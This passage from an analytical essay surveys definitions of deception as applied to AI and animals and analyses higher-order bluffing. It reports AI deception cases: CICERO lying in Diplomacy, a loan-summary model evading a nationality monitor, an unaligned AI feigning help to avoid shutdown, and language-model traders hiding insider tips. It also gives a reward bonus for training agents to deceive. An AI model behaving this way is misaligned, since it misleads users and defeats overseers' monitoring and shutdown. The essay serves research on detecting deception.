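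Carson's deceiver intends the target to have a false belief, whereas Ward and colleagues' deceiver intends the target to make a certain decision, so there is no need to find an intention about someone else's mind in a trained policy. But under Ward and colleagues' definition, a false belief that affects no decision in the game does not count. The recipient of the Nigerian inheritance letter who believes the story but has no money to send could not pay the fee whether or not they knew the truth. In a game where paying is the only decision, this recipient therefore counts as having no belief about the inheritance, and the swindler has deceived nobody.

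### Honest speakers who mislead

Ward and colleagues use two further examples to check that the definition excludes innocent speakers. In the first, a submarine has to tell another where a minefield lies. It sends the true location, but noise garbles the message and the other submarine forms a false belief. The sender meant to influence the other's course, but under the definition of intention, an agent intends the best outcome it can bring about for whatever it influences. The sender meant the other submarine to avoid the mines, so it did not intend the decision that the garbled message produced, and the first condition for deception is not met.

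In the other example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball "in" when it was out. The umpire does intend the player to accept the call, and the player now has a false belief. The third condition fails because the umpire believes the call. The behavioural test confirms this, since an umpire who had known the ball was out would have called it "out".

### A target that is right on average

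The target in the war game might seem not to be deceived, because its estimate is the best it could make from what it can see. It thinks the signaller is 90% likely to be strong, and over many games 90% of signallers are strong. It also knows that weak signallers defend.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum essay, raises the same worry about a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal. Once the prey has adapted to allow for the chance that the signal comes from a predator, the signal no longer moves the prey's estimate in the wrong direction. The essay cites Fallis and Lewis as accepting that such a signal is not deceptive, even though it seems to be.

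In economics, a version of this argument holds that a predictable bias cannot deceive a rational receiver (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026, *Truth and Deception*). If a firm adds ten million dollars to its reported profits every year and investors know this, they subtract ten million to get the true figure, so the firm's lie does not deceive them. But this works only because the inflated figure still rises and falls with the true one. In the war game, weak and strong signallers do the same thing, so the target cannot infer a signaller's strength from its behaviour.

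Bertomeu and Cheynel's own measure of deception captures false beliefs even when the receiver is right on average. They compare the receiver's expectation with that of the better-informed sender, and make the penalty for deceiving grow with the square of the gap. In the war game, the target's probability that the signaller is strong is 0.9 too high when the signaller is weak and 0.1 too low when it is strong. Weighted by how often each happens, the errors cancel (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0), but the squared errors average 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, compared with 0 if weak signallers honestly retreated. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, also finds that deception is compatible with equilibrium, where no player is wrong about another's policy.

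The target is therefore right about signallers in general, but it is deceived about the particular signaller it faces in one game out of ten. In that game, it acts differently than it would have if it had known the facts, and the signaller chose its action to get this result.

However, the signaller did not create the false belief. Before seeing any action, the target already thought the signaller was 90% likely to be strong and would have held back. By bluffing, the signaller only avoids the retreat that would have corrected the belief. Chisholm and Feehan's broad view of deception covers this case, as does any definition that includes maintaining a false belief, but Carson's short wording fits it badly.

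A more serious weakness is that the behavioural test infers belief from a decision, and decisions also depend on the stakes. Suppose attacking a weak signaller were worth 10 to the target instead of 1. Against a signaller that always defends, attacking would then earn 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, while holding back would still earn 0.9. The target would attack, just as it would if it knew the signaller was weak, so by the test it would believe the signaller is weak even though it thinks this only 10% likely. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than a continuous measure, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

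### Early attempts to train deception away

Because the definition refers only to behaviour, a program can check for deception by computing what each agent would do under the relevant changes. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) built such a checker and used it on agents learning to play two small games. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to deceive in both.

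The first safeguard, path-specific objectives, removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. In the war game, this leaves only the 1 point for taking the preferred action, so the signaller learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The second, shielding, runs the checker on each new policy and keeps a known honest policy unless the new one passes. Both safeguards produced the best honest policy in the war game.

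In the other game, the signaller sees a number X (0, 1 or 2, equally likely) and names a number to the target, which then bets on X. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more if the target bets on the next number up. Even if the signaller misreports X every time this happens, a target that follows its reports is right 90% of the time. Guessing would be right only a third of the time, so the target keeps trusting the signaller. Shielding again produced the best honest policy. The signaller learned nothing with path-specific objectives, because influencing the target was its only source of reward. Path-specific objectives block teaching and coordination as well as deception.

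These were proofs of concept. Each game lasted one step, the target's policy never changed, and the checker examined every possible situation, which would be impractical in a large environment. Shielding also requires an honest policy to start from.

### Dropping intention

A year before the war game, the same researchers tried to do without both belief and intention. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines only an incentive to deceive. Its example is a shutdown game in which an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and knows which it is. The AI chooses whether to help, and then a human who cannot see its type decides whether to shut it down. The AI gets 1 for acting according to its type and −1 for acting against it, plus 10 if it stays on or −10 if it is shut down. If the human shuts down every AI that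 doesn't help, an unaligned AI gets 9 by helping and −9 by refusing. So every AI helps, and the human never shuts one down.

Roughly, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type if its policy influences the human's decision but would stop doing so if the human could see its type, and if seeing the type would change the human's decision. Both conditions hold here. The definition is broad enough to cover an AI that misleads someone as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, and one that denies a human access to information the AI itself does not have. The 2023 intention and belief conditions are meant to exclude such cases.

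The shutdown game also shows a problem with equating belief with action. If the AI always helps, the human still thinks it equally likely to be aligned or not, and has no reason to prefer shutting it down or leaving it running. A human who leaves it running acts as they would if they knew it was aligned, so by the 2023 test they believe that it is. On Mahon's view, the human doesn't hold this belief and is merely ignorant of the AI's type.

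Another way to drop intention is to build on the biologists' benefit condition. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton and colleagues start from a definition by William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who study animal communication. A signal Y is deceptive if

1. a receiver registers Y from a signaller;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X;
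3. X is not in fact the case.

Kenton and colleagues add that Y may be the withholding of a signal. Searcy and Nowicki left this out because animals mostly signal where nobody expects cooperation, such as in fights and courtship. People, however, want AI systems to cooperate with them.

Under the benefit condition, an untrue signal that gains the AI nothing is an error, not deception. Kenton and colleagues think this condition is easier to apply to AI than to animals, because designers know what they trained a system to maximise, while biologists have to infer an animal's benefit from its evolutionary fitness. They also allow for a system whose goal differs from its training objective. Benefit would then mean advancing the goal that the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations suggests. But having to infer that goal brings back the difficulty that dropping intention was supposed to remove.

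In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. "Systematic" excludes accidents. A system deceives if its behaviour tends to produce false beliefs and the best explanation is that something other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, shaped that behaviour. The researchers suspect that some AI systems have beliefs and goals, but they do not want the response to the risk of deception to wait for philosophers to agree on this question.

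Park and colleagues' best-known case is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances, and tried to train to be largely honest. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, it told Germany that it was ready to attack. Since the agreement with Germany came first, the attack was not just a later change of plan. On another occasion, CICERO explained a ten-minute outage by saying that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Almost any definition would count the North Sea plot as deception. But Park and colleagues also count language models that repeat common misconceptions because they learned to imitate human text. Such a model may reliably mislead people, but it can imitate the text successfully whether or not anyone believes it.

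### Signal, belief, action and gain

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey of the field, give the most explicit definition of this kind. At time t, a signaller sends a signal Y to a receiver, who forms a belief X about the state of things and takes an action A. The signal is deceptive if

1. A brings the signaller an actual or potential gain in utility, which may be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect;
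2. A is a rational response to X, under some model of decision-making or bounded rationality;
3. X is objectively misaligned with what the signaller believes, though it need not be false as a matter of fact.

A weak signaller in the war game meets these conditions. When it defends, the target believes it is strong. Given that belief, the target's rational response is to hold back, so the signaller gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

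The third condition is surprising because it compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's and not with the facts, although Chen and colleagues otherwise describe deception as producing false beliefs. Under this condition, Ibbieta deceived the guards if he gained anything by sending them to the cemetery, even though Gris was there. That agrees with Simpson and with Sarkadi and colleagues, but not with Carson. For longer interactions, Chen and colleagues do compare beliefs with the facts. They define sustained deception as a receiver's beliefs persistently diverging from reality in a way that raises the signaller's utility.

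The condition also requires us to know what the signaller believes. The definition doesn't use intention, but it needs an account of belief as much as Ward and colleagues' definition does. It could use theirs, but then a signaller that does the same thing whatever the facts would have no belief, and the receiver's belief would have nothing to differ from.

The three conditions alone also don't exclude accidents. If the submarine's garbled message happened to sink a rival, the sender would gain from a rational response to a belief that it did not share. Chen and colleagues add three tests for such cases, which they use to separate deception from hallucination, a model's production of made-up content. The signal must become more likely as its utility to the signaller rises, recur in similar situations, and work through the receiver's beliefs and actions, which an experimenter can check by intervening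 on them. A model that invents a reference because it has no real one has made an error, even if the reference happens to please the user. It becomes deception when the model invents references consistently, in a way that wins trust.

### Four test cases

Honest error, hallucination, camouflage and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right) show where the two approaches differ. The table shows how each approach classifies these cases and how its defenders can reply to the other side.

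| Case | If deception requires intention | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error: an umpire wrongly calls a ball in | Not deception, because the umpire believes the call. Any gain to the umpire is irrelevant. | Not deception for Chen and colleagues, because player and umpire agree. Searcy and Nowicki's wording would catch an umpire who happened to gain; the reply is that one lucky gain is not a pattern. |
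| Hallucination: a model cites an article that does not exist | Not deception if the model would have cited it whatever the reader went on to do. A falsehood needs a purpose to be deceptive. | Not deception unless it recurs and becomes more frequent where it pays. A pattern of this kind is evidence enough, without any claim about purpose. |
| Camouflage: a bird takes a stick insect for a twig | Not deception, because the insect does not choose its appearance. Otherwise a body shape and a plan would belong in one category. | Deception on the signalling view, because the bird flies on and the insect survives. The bird is just as wrong as if the insect had planned it. |
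| Sycophancy: a chatbot endorses a user's mistake | Deception only if the chatbot does not share the mistake, and would have corrected it had the user's approval been certain. Otherwise it is a bad habit. | Deception for Park and colleagues and for Chen and colleagues, because it is regular and wins approval. The user stays wrong whatever lies behind it. |

The test for intention is ambiguous when applied to camouflage. If birds paid no attention to shape, an individual stick insect would still look the same, so the insect fails the test. But its species would probably have evolved to look different over many generations, so the shape passes if we treat natural selection as having "chosen" it.

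The same question arises for trained networks, because training resembles selection. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. Without the monitor, training would probably have produced a model that mentioned nationality outright. It is less clear what the finished model would do if someone switched the monitor off. A model that was hiding something would no longer have a reason to hide it, whereas one that had only learned a habit would carry on as before. Sahbane and colleagues treat an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. This leaves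 open whether the model itself must adapt or whether adaptation during training is enough.

The sides disagree about whether sycophancy counts as deception partly because they have different purposes. Park and colleagues want to know which systems mislead people, and a sycophantic chatbot does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* sets sycophancy aside because developers can measure it from the outside and reduce it through training. A system that deceives strategically and understands its situation might work against both the measurement and the training. This is a good reason for anyone relying on behavioural tests to keep intention in the definition.

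### Whether intention can really be dropped

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues against judging deception by outcomes alone. A machine could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of its runs it would trade and deny it, and the transcripts would look like deceit even though the machine did not choose the denial for its effect on anyone.

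Park and colleagues could answer that a coin toss is not systematic. But if the coins were biased so that the machine traded 90% of the time and denied trading 90% of the time, 81% of its runs would look deceitful, and anyone who trusted its reports would regularly be misled. Regularity alone is therefore not enough to make behaviour deceptive. Chen and colleagues' requirement that a signal become more likely as its utility rises excludes this machine, because it denies trading just as often when it has not traded.

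A signaller in the war game defends whether it is weak or strong, so, like the coin machine, it does the same thing whether or not it has something to hide. A test that compares those two cases would therefore count neither agent as deceptive. To tell the agents apart, we have to change what the signal is worth. If the target were certain to hold back, a weak signaller would stop defending, while the coin machine would go on denying its trades at the same rate. This is Ward and colleagues' test for intention. A definition that omits the word "intention" but still excludes accidents ends up relying on the same test of what the agent would otherwise have done.

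The two camps therefore disagree less than their terminology suggests. They still disagree about false beliefs that a system produces regularly but not as a means to an end, such as the misconceptions repeated by a language model trained to imitate people. Shkolnikov accepts that Park and colleagues' broad definition is useful for classifying risks, but finds it too coarse to explain why a system misled someone. That seems right, because a person who has read a false claim needs it corrected whatever its cause, while a developer trying to prevent such claims has to know whether to fix the training data or the incentives.

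Definitions based on gain can also be too broad. In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez shows that some functional theories classify perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. He studies a sender and a receiver whose interests only partly coincide and who jointly manage a channel of communication. As a crude illustration, the two might agree on a code with fewer words than there are situations to report. The sender will then sometimes use a word when its usual meaning is false, and may gain from the response, although both parties accepted the code. Requiring that the sender intend the receiver's decision would not obviously help, since the sender does want that response. Such a case seems to lack exploitation, which neither gain nor intention captures.

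An experimenter can at least check whether a false report depends on its being able to mislead someone. Shkolnikov asked two open-weight language models, each playing a trader who had acted on a tip, whether they had received inside information, and varied whether the manager reading the report already knew. With no money at stake, one model's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know, and the other's was 13 points higher. The coin machine's reports would not change with what the manager knew. The effect in the language models depended heavily on wording, and shrank to 8 points and 1 point when the question was phrased negatively.

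## What makes a deceiver first-order, second-order or n-th-order

The two trader models in Shkolnikov's experiment were more likely to conceal a tip from a manager who did not already know about it. A more sophisticated trader would also take into account what the manager expects it to say, and whether the manager knows that it has done so. Researchers call this higher-order deception, but they have no standard definition of it. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), for example, describes a deceiver that models the target's mind, but its definition of deception, which matches Sarkadi and colleagues', does not distinguish between orders. Other researchers rank agents by the depth of their theory of mind or by the number of beliefs nested in their goals, and they start counting from different numbers.

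For most of this work, an n-th-order deceiver can be defined as an agent that models its target's beliefs up to order n and acts either to make one of those beliefs false or to exploit one that is already false.

A first-order deceiver represents what the target believes about the world. Children can do this at around age four, according to *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*. A child hiding a toy under one cup can lay false tracks to another, reasoning that the seeker will think the toy is where the tracks lead.

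Ranking deceivers by order only makes sense if they plan around a target's beliefs, so an agent with no model of those beliefs is not on this scale, even if it misleads people. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes an agent that competes with a participant who can read its expressions and movements. With zero-order theory of mind, the agent goes straight to the reward box, and if it reacts badly to the participant's approach, it does so because it dislikes the approach. With first-order theory of mind, it represents what the participant believes and gives misleading cues. Definitions of deception that don't require intention could still count the zero-order agent as a deceiver if its reactions regularly misled people to its advantage.

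Exploiting a false belief should count as deception only if it helps to keep the belief in place. In a story from *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Ayla moves a chocolate from a drawer to a toy box, and Murat sees her do it through a window without her noticing. Ayla now falsely believes that Murat believes the chocolate is in the drawer. If Murat then searches the drawer in front of her and looks disappointed, he helps to maintain a false belief he did not create, so he deceives her on any definition that includes maintaining an error. If he just waits for her to leave and takes the chocolate, he profits from her mistake without affecting it, which is not deception even on Carson's wider wording.

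### Bluff, double bluff and triple bluff

Mahon gives the best-known examples of the first three orders in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*. He distinguishes them by what the speaker thinks about the audience's trust. In an ordinary bluff, the speaker thinks the audience trusts him, so he says something false. In a double bluff, he thinks the audience secretly distrusts him, so he tells the truth. In a triple bluff, the distrust is open, and the speaker thinks the audience expects a double bluff, so he says something false.

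The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an old joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel truthfully says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, complaining that Pavel said Pinsk only to make him think of Minsk, when Pavel is going to Pinsk. If Pavel was attempting a double bluff, it failed because Trofim expected one. A more devious Pavel, who really was going to Minsk, could say "Pinsk" to the same Trofim and be believed.

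A double bluff is not a lie, because the speaker believes what he says. Philosophers disagree about whether a triple bluff is a lie. It is on the traditional definition, but not for Simpson or for Chisholm and Feehan, who think a liar has to invite trust, because Pavel is relying on distrust. Trofim is deceived whether or not Pavel has lied.

In the two-room game, with the prize in room B, the three tricks look like this:

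| Trick | What the deceiver thinks the target believes | Message | Target searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff (first order) | The prize is in the room named. | "A" | A |
| Double bluff (second order) | The deceiver believes the prize is in the room it did not name. | "B" | A |
| Triple bluff (third order) | The deceiver believes that the target thinks the message is false. | "A" | A |

These numbers depend on how much of the target's reasoning we write out. In Mahon's double bluff the distrust is secret, so the target also believes that the deceiver believes that the target trusts the deceiver, which is a third-order belief. But an agent that has noticed that the target always searches the room the agent doesn't name can mislead it by telling the truth, without knowing why the target does this. The table gives the fewest layers needed to explain the target's mistake. A particular deceiver's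 order depends on its model of the target, which we can't determine from the message alone.

### How deep the model goes, and which belief ends up false

"Order" can refer to the depth of the model a deceiver needs for planning or to the level of the belief it wants to make false. These often differ, as in a double bluff, where the deceiver needs a second-order model but the target goes to the wrong room because of a first-order false belief, "the prize is in A".

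*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) presents a game with this gap, called *Rescue the General*. The blue team tries to drag a general to the edge of the map, the red team tries to find and shoot him, and blue soldiers cannot see which team anyone else belongs to. A red soldier who shoots towards the general reveals its team only if the blue onlooker knows that the red soldier can see him. The red soldier therefore needs a second-order belief, an estimate of what the onlooker thinks the red soldier has seen. But the false belief it tries to induce is only about which team it is on.

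The red soldier learns to do this through a bonus added to its reward. For an action a, it computes

ρ = π_red(a | h) / Σ_z P(z) π_z(a | h)

Here h is the red soldier's estimate of what the onlooker thinks it has observed, π_z(a | h) is the probability that a soldier on team z takes action a after observing h, and P(z) is the probability the onlooker currently assigns to team z. The bonus is −log ρ. Suppose the onlooker thinks the soldier is equally likely to be red or blue, and red soldiers would take some action 80% of the time and blue soldiers 20%. Seeing that action would raise the onlooker's probability of "red" from 0.5 to 0.8, so ρ is 1.6 and the soldier loses 0.47 points. An action that red soldiers would take 20% of the time and blue soldiers 80% would lower the probability to 0.2, for a bonus of 0.92.

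Other deceivers do aim at a second-order belief, as the crime boss does when he tells a suspected informant that there are no informants. Something similar happens in the party game *Werewolf*, where one player has to avoid being identified as the werewolf. *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013) describes a version in which a program plays the werewolf. The program can try to make a victim suspect somebody else, which targets a first-order belief, or pretend to share the victim's suspicions, which gives the victim a false belief about what the werewolf believes.

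An ordinary lie usually creates a false belief about the world and a false belief about what the liar believes. According to Chisholm and Feehan, a liar normally tries to convey the falsehood that he believes his own statement, and the hearer's mistake about the world follows from that. But a deceiver can also leave the second-order belief true. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Glen Newey, Sarah wants Andrew to buy shares in Cadbury, so she wants him to believe, falsely, that Kraft is about to bid for the company. Andrew distrusts her. Denying that there is a bid and hoping he concludes the opposite seems too risky, so she has Charlie, whom Andrew trusts, tell him that a bid is coming and that Sarah doesn't believe it. Then she tells Andrew that a bid is coming. He concludes that she meant to lie but told the truth by mistake. His belief about the bid is false,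 but he correctly believes that Sarah doesn't expect one.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) varied the order of the beliefs that language models had to induce. One goal, for example, was to make a character falsely believe that another character believes an object is in a certain room. The models moved characters and objects around to control what each character saw. On goals that involved false beliefs, older models did worse with second-order beliefs than with first-order ones, while people and newer models did about equally well on both. The characters always went where the model sent them and never suspected a trick. The task requires keeping track of who saw what, but not working out how a suspicious opponent will read a message, so a model could do well at it and still fail to deceive a target that expects to be lied to.

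### A target of unknown depth

Suppose the prize in the two-room game is in room B and the target is one of three types, which the deceiver cannot tell apart:

| Type of target | Probability | Searches after "A" | Searches after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the message | 0.5 | A | B |
| Expects a lie, so reverses the message | 0.3 | B | A |
| Expects a double bluff, so follows the message | 0.2 | A | B |

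Saying "A" misleads both types that follow the message, so it works with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Saying "B", which is true, misleads only the type that reverses it, so it works with probability 0.3. The deceiver should therefore lie, for an expected payoff of 0.7. If it knew the target's type before speaking, it could always choose the message that misleads, and its expected payoff would be 1.

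More generally, if r is the probability that the target reverses the message, a lie succeeds with probability 1 − r and the truth succeeds with probability r. The deceiver should tell the truth only when r is above one half. It doesn't need to know why the other targets follow the message. When it lies by saying "A", it bluffs a trusting target and triple-bluffs one that expects a double bluff, and both search room A. A deceiver that had no concept of triple bluffs, but knew that 70% of targets search the room named, would do just as well.

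A deceiver's best message alternates between a lie and the truth as the target reasons further. The deceiver should lie to a target that trusts it, tell the truth to one that expects a lie, lie to one that expects a double bluff, and tell the truth to one that expects a triple bluff. If it misjudges the target by one step, it sends the wrong message and loses the prize, but if it is wrong by two steps, it still sends the right message.

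The choice alternates because there are only two rooms. In *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, it cycles through three moves. Suppose both players have mostly been playing rock. A zero-order player, which has no theory of mind, expects more rock and plays paper. A first-order player expects its opponent to reason this way and play paper, so it plays scissors. A second-order player expects scissors and plays rock. By the same logic, a third-order player would play paper, like the zero-order player.

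### When both sides are fully rational

None of this helps against an opponent that can follow the reasoning as far as it goes. Suppose the deceiver names the true room with probability t, whichever room that is, and the target knows t. Starting from even odds, a target that hears "A" gives room A a probability of

½t / (½t + ½(1 − t)) = t

If t is above ½, the target does best to follow the message, so the deceiver would gain by lying more often. If t is below ½, the target does best to reverse the message, so the deceiver would gain by telling the truth more often. t = ½ is the only value at which neither side can exploit the other. The deceiver is then as likely to say "A" when the prize is in B as when it is in A. In the terms of *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, the likelihood ratio is one, so the target learns nothing from the message and each player wins half the time.

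The target still searches the empty room in half of these games, but it does so out of ignorance, and it knows it is ignorant. On Carson's definition, nobody has deceived it. The war game had a different result because its target already leaned towards one answer, whereas the target in the two-room game has no leaning for the deceiver to preserve.

Playing this way requires no theory of mind, since the deceiver can toss a coin. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to choose each move with probability one third, and de Weerd and colleagues point out that one of their zero-order agents does this if it starts with even beliefs and never learns. Unlimited reasoning about the other player thus leads to the same behaviour as none. Differences in order matter when at least one side stops between these extremes or fails to be random. People are bad at producing random sequences, which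 gives an opponent patterns to exploit.

### How the different counts line up

Different fields describe the same agent by different numbers. Besides the order of the agent's own beliefs, they use at least three other counts.

An agent's theory-of-mind order is one less than the order of its own beliefs. An agent that thinks only about the world has first-order beliefs, so its theory-of-mind order is zero.

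Dennett's orders of intentionality, which are common in research on animals, start one step lower. *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication* explains them with the example of a hot coal. Someone who picks it up and yelps in pain shows zero-order intentionality, because the yelp is only a reaction. Calling "stop there" to keep another person away from the coal is first-order. Telling them the coal is still hot, so that they know it, is second-order. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* explains that an alarm call can also be zero-order, if the animal calls simply because it is frightened, or first-order, if it wants to influence what others do.

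Some recursive probabilistic models use depth of mentalising, which starts at −1 for an agent that has no model of others at all. The counts correspond roughly as follows:

| What the agent represents | Order of its own beliefs | Theory-of-mind order | Depth of mentalising | Dennett's order of intentionality | Order as a deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | none needed | none | −1 | 0 | none |
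| The world, including how others behave | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| What others believe about the world | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| What others believe about someone's beliefs | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| What others believe about beliefs about beliefs | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The top row matches least closely, because an agent with a depth of −1 may still pursue goals, and Dennett would then classify it as first-order.

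Dennett's scheme and the table also differ on desires. Dennett counts any mental state about a mental state, so a belief about what somebody wants is second-order. The table counts only beliefs about beliefs. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a deceiver misleads its victim about the deceiver's type. If that type consists of the deceiver's preferences, the victim's false belief is first-order in the table and second-order on Dennett's scheme.

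Economists use another count in their models of players who reason a limited number of steps. Their level-0 player chooses according to a known probability distribution, and a level-1 player responds to that distribution, so a player's level is roughly one higher than its theory-of-mind order. De Weerd and colleagues also note that these models mostly concern games played once, whereas their own agents learn about an opponent over many rounds.

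### Why behaviour alone fits several orders

Courtland (2015), in *Detecting Animal Deception*, uses "higher-order deception" for any deception in which the deceiver means to manipulate the target's mental states. In the table's terms, a deceiver that means to manipulate beliefs is only first-order. Researchers have argued for decades about whether any animal other than humans deceives in this way.

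Courtland uses a four-level scale by the psychologist Robert Mitchell. At the first level, an animal's appearance deceives, as when a butterfly's wingtips look like the head of a predator. At the second, the animal has an inborn response to what another animal does. For example, the angler fish moves its worm-like lure only when prey is present. At the third, the animal has learned the deceptive behavior, like a dog that limps because limping has gotten it petted before. Only an animal at the fourth level intends to deceive.

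Telling the third level from the fourth is hard. Dennett discusses a dog whose owner was sitting in the only chair she was allowed to sleep in. When whimpering didn't work, she scratched at the front door. Her owner got up to let her out, and she ran back and climbed into the chair. She may have wanted him to believe that she needed to go out, or she may have learned only that scratching the door makes him walk to it. Dennett favours the second explanation, which doesn't require the dog to have beliefs about her owner's beliefs. He would be more impressed if she got her owner out of the chair in a different way, such as by looking out of the window and growling.

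Collecting more stories of this kind doesn't help much. When Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne asked primatologists for isolated cases they had seen over the years, Irwin Bernstein replied that "the plural of 'anecdote' is not 'data'". Courtland points out that if an animal performs a trick once, it may be a coincidence, and if it performs the trick often, it has probably learned it by trial and error. An entirely new trick wouldn't show insight either, even if past training couldn't explain it. Bennett argues in *Thoughts about Thoughts* that if nothing in the animal's experience connected the act with its result, the act was lucky or miraculous, not insightful.

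Courtland's solution is to look for whether the animal can produce the same mental state in others by different means and use that state for different ends. Suppose a low-ranking monkey sees a falling rock scare its rivals away from a watering hole. If it later pushes a rock down the cliff, it may just be copying what worked. But if it also hides behind the cliff and makes a frightening noise, and on other occasions uses fear to protect food or escape an attacker, it probably understands that fear makes the others run.

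This makes the simpler explanation less plausible, but does not rule it out. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* lists two ways an animal might predict others without reading minds. It could generalise from experience of where others look and what they do next, with no concept of seeing. Or it could work out what it would do itself in the other's position. Either method would let it vary its tricks. Fear is also not a belief, so the monkey could pass Courtland's test without representing its rivals as mistaken. The argument continues over new species. *Catch me if you can* presents the flexible dodging of wild black-striped mice as a sign of intentional deception, and also considers the view that it is only behavioural.

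Children's answers are ambiguous in the same way. A child who is asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate may wrongly say "the toy box". That would be the right answer if the question were where the chocolate is or where Murat will look, so it fits both zero-order and first-order reasoning. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, children also start to lie spontaneously between the ages of two and three, before they can usually pass Maxi's test. Their first lies therefore raise the same doubt as young children's hide-and-seek tricks.

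Artificial agents face this problem when they try to work out each other's order. De Weerd and colleagues gave theirs a rule that favours the simpler explanation. Each agent keeps a confidence level for each order of theory of mind, and raises its confidence in a higher order only when that order correctly predicts a move that no lower order predicted. In one example, an agent's first-order and second-order models both predict scissors, and the opponent plays scissors. The agent's confidence in the first-order model rises from 0.9 to 0.96, while its confidence in the second-order model stays at 0.1.

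An experimenter can test a deceiver's order by changing what the target knows, which is better than waiting for a revealing move. In the two-room game, deceivers of every order should lie to a trusting target. If somebody warns the target that the deceiver lies, and the deceiver learns of the warning without the target realising, a second-order deceiver should switch to the truth. A first-order deceiver that considers only what the target believes about the room would go on lying. If the target then discovers that the deceiver knows about the warning, the distrust is open, as in Mahon's triple bluff. A deceiver limited to the second order should keep telling the truth, while a third-order deceiver should go back to lying.

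Even this only works the first few times, because an agent that has gone through enough of these trials could learn which message wins after which kind of warning, much as Dennett's dog may have learned about the door. An experimenter testing a dog would have to keep inventing new warnings. In a program like the one by Dias and colleagues, the number of levels is a setting that anyone can look up, but a trained network has no such setting.

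## Nested beliefs in logic, planning programs and games seen differently by each player

To plan a double bluff, a program needs a way to record what the target believes about the deceiver, and rules for predicting how a message will change those beliefs. Logicians, programmers and game theorists have each developed their own methods for this.

### A lie as an update

Epistemic logic nests belief operators like the notation for Donald and Ivan, so B_a B_b p means that a believes that b believes p. Logicians interpret such formulas with a diagram of possible states. An agent believes p if p is true in every state that the agent considers possible. The two-room game has two states, one for each location of the prize. The target considers both possible, so it has no belief about which room holds the prize, while the deceiver considers only the actual state possible. To check B_a B_b p, we take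 each state that a considers possible, find the states that b would consider possible there, and check whether p is true in all the states found for b.

*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* reviews earlier attempts to define lying in this language. In O'Neill's 2003 version, a lies to b that p if a tells b that p while believing that p is false (B_a ¬p). Sakama and colleagues added the condition that a intends b to believe p. These formulas determine whether a statement is a lie, but not what the hearer believes afterwards.

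Later logics treat the lie as an event that changes the diagram. Suppose the prize is in room B and the deceiver says "A":

1. There are two possible events, a sincere statement by a deceiver that believes the prize is in A, and a lie by one that believes it is in B.
2. The deceiver knows that the lie is taking place. A trusting target thinks it is hearing the sincere statement.
3. A sincere statement could occur only if the deceiver believed the prize was in A, so the target stops considering B possible.

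The target now believes that the prize is in A and that the deceiver believes so too. The deceiver still believes that the prize is in B, and that the target has been fooled. One update produces both false beliefs that an ordinary lie creates.

The update in step 2 shows what the target will believe if it trusts the deceiver, but not whether it will. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three types of hearer, which differ in how they respond to a lie that contradicts something they already believe. Suppose the target is certain that the prize is in B and hears "A". A credulous target accepts the message, but because it had already ruled out A, no possible states remain. By the definition of belief, it then trivially believes everything, including contradictions. A sceptical target rejects the message. A target that revises its beliefs ranks states by plausibility and can switch to believing that the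 prize is in A.

### Limiting how deep an agent can reason

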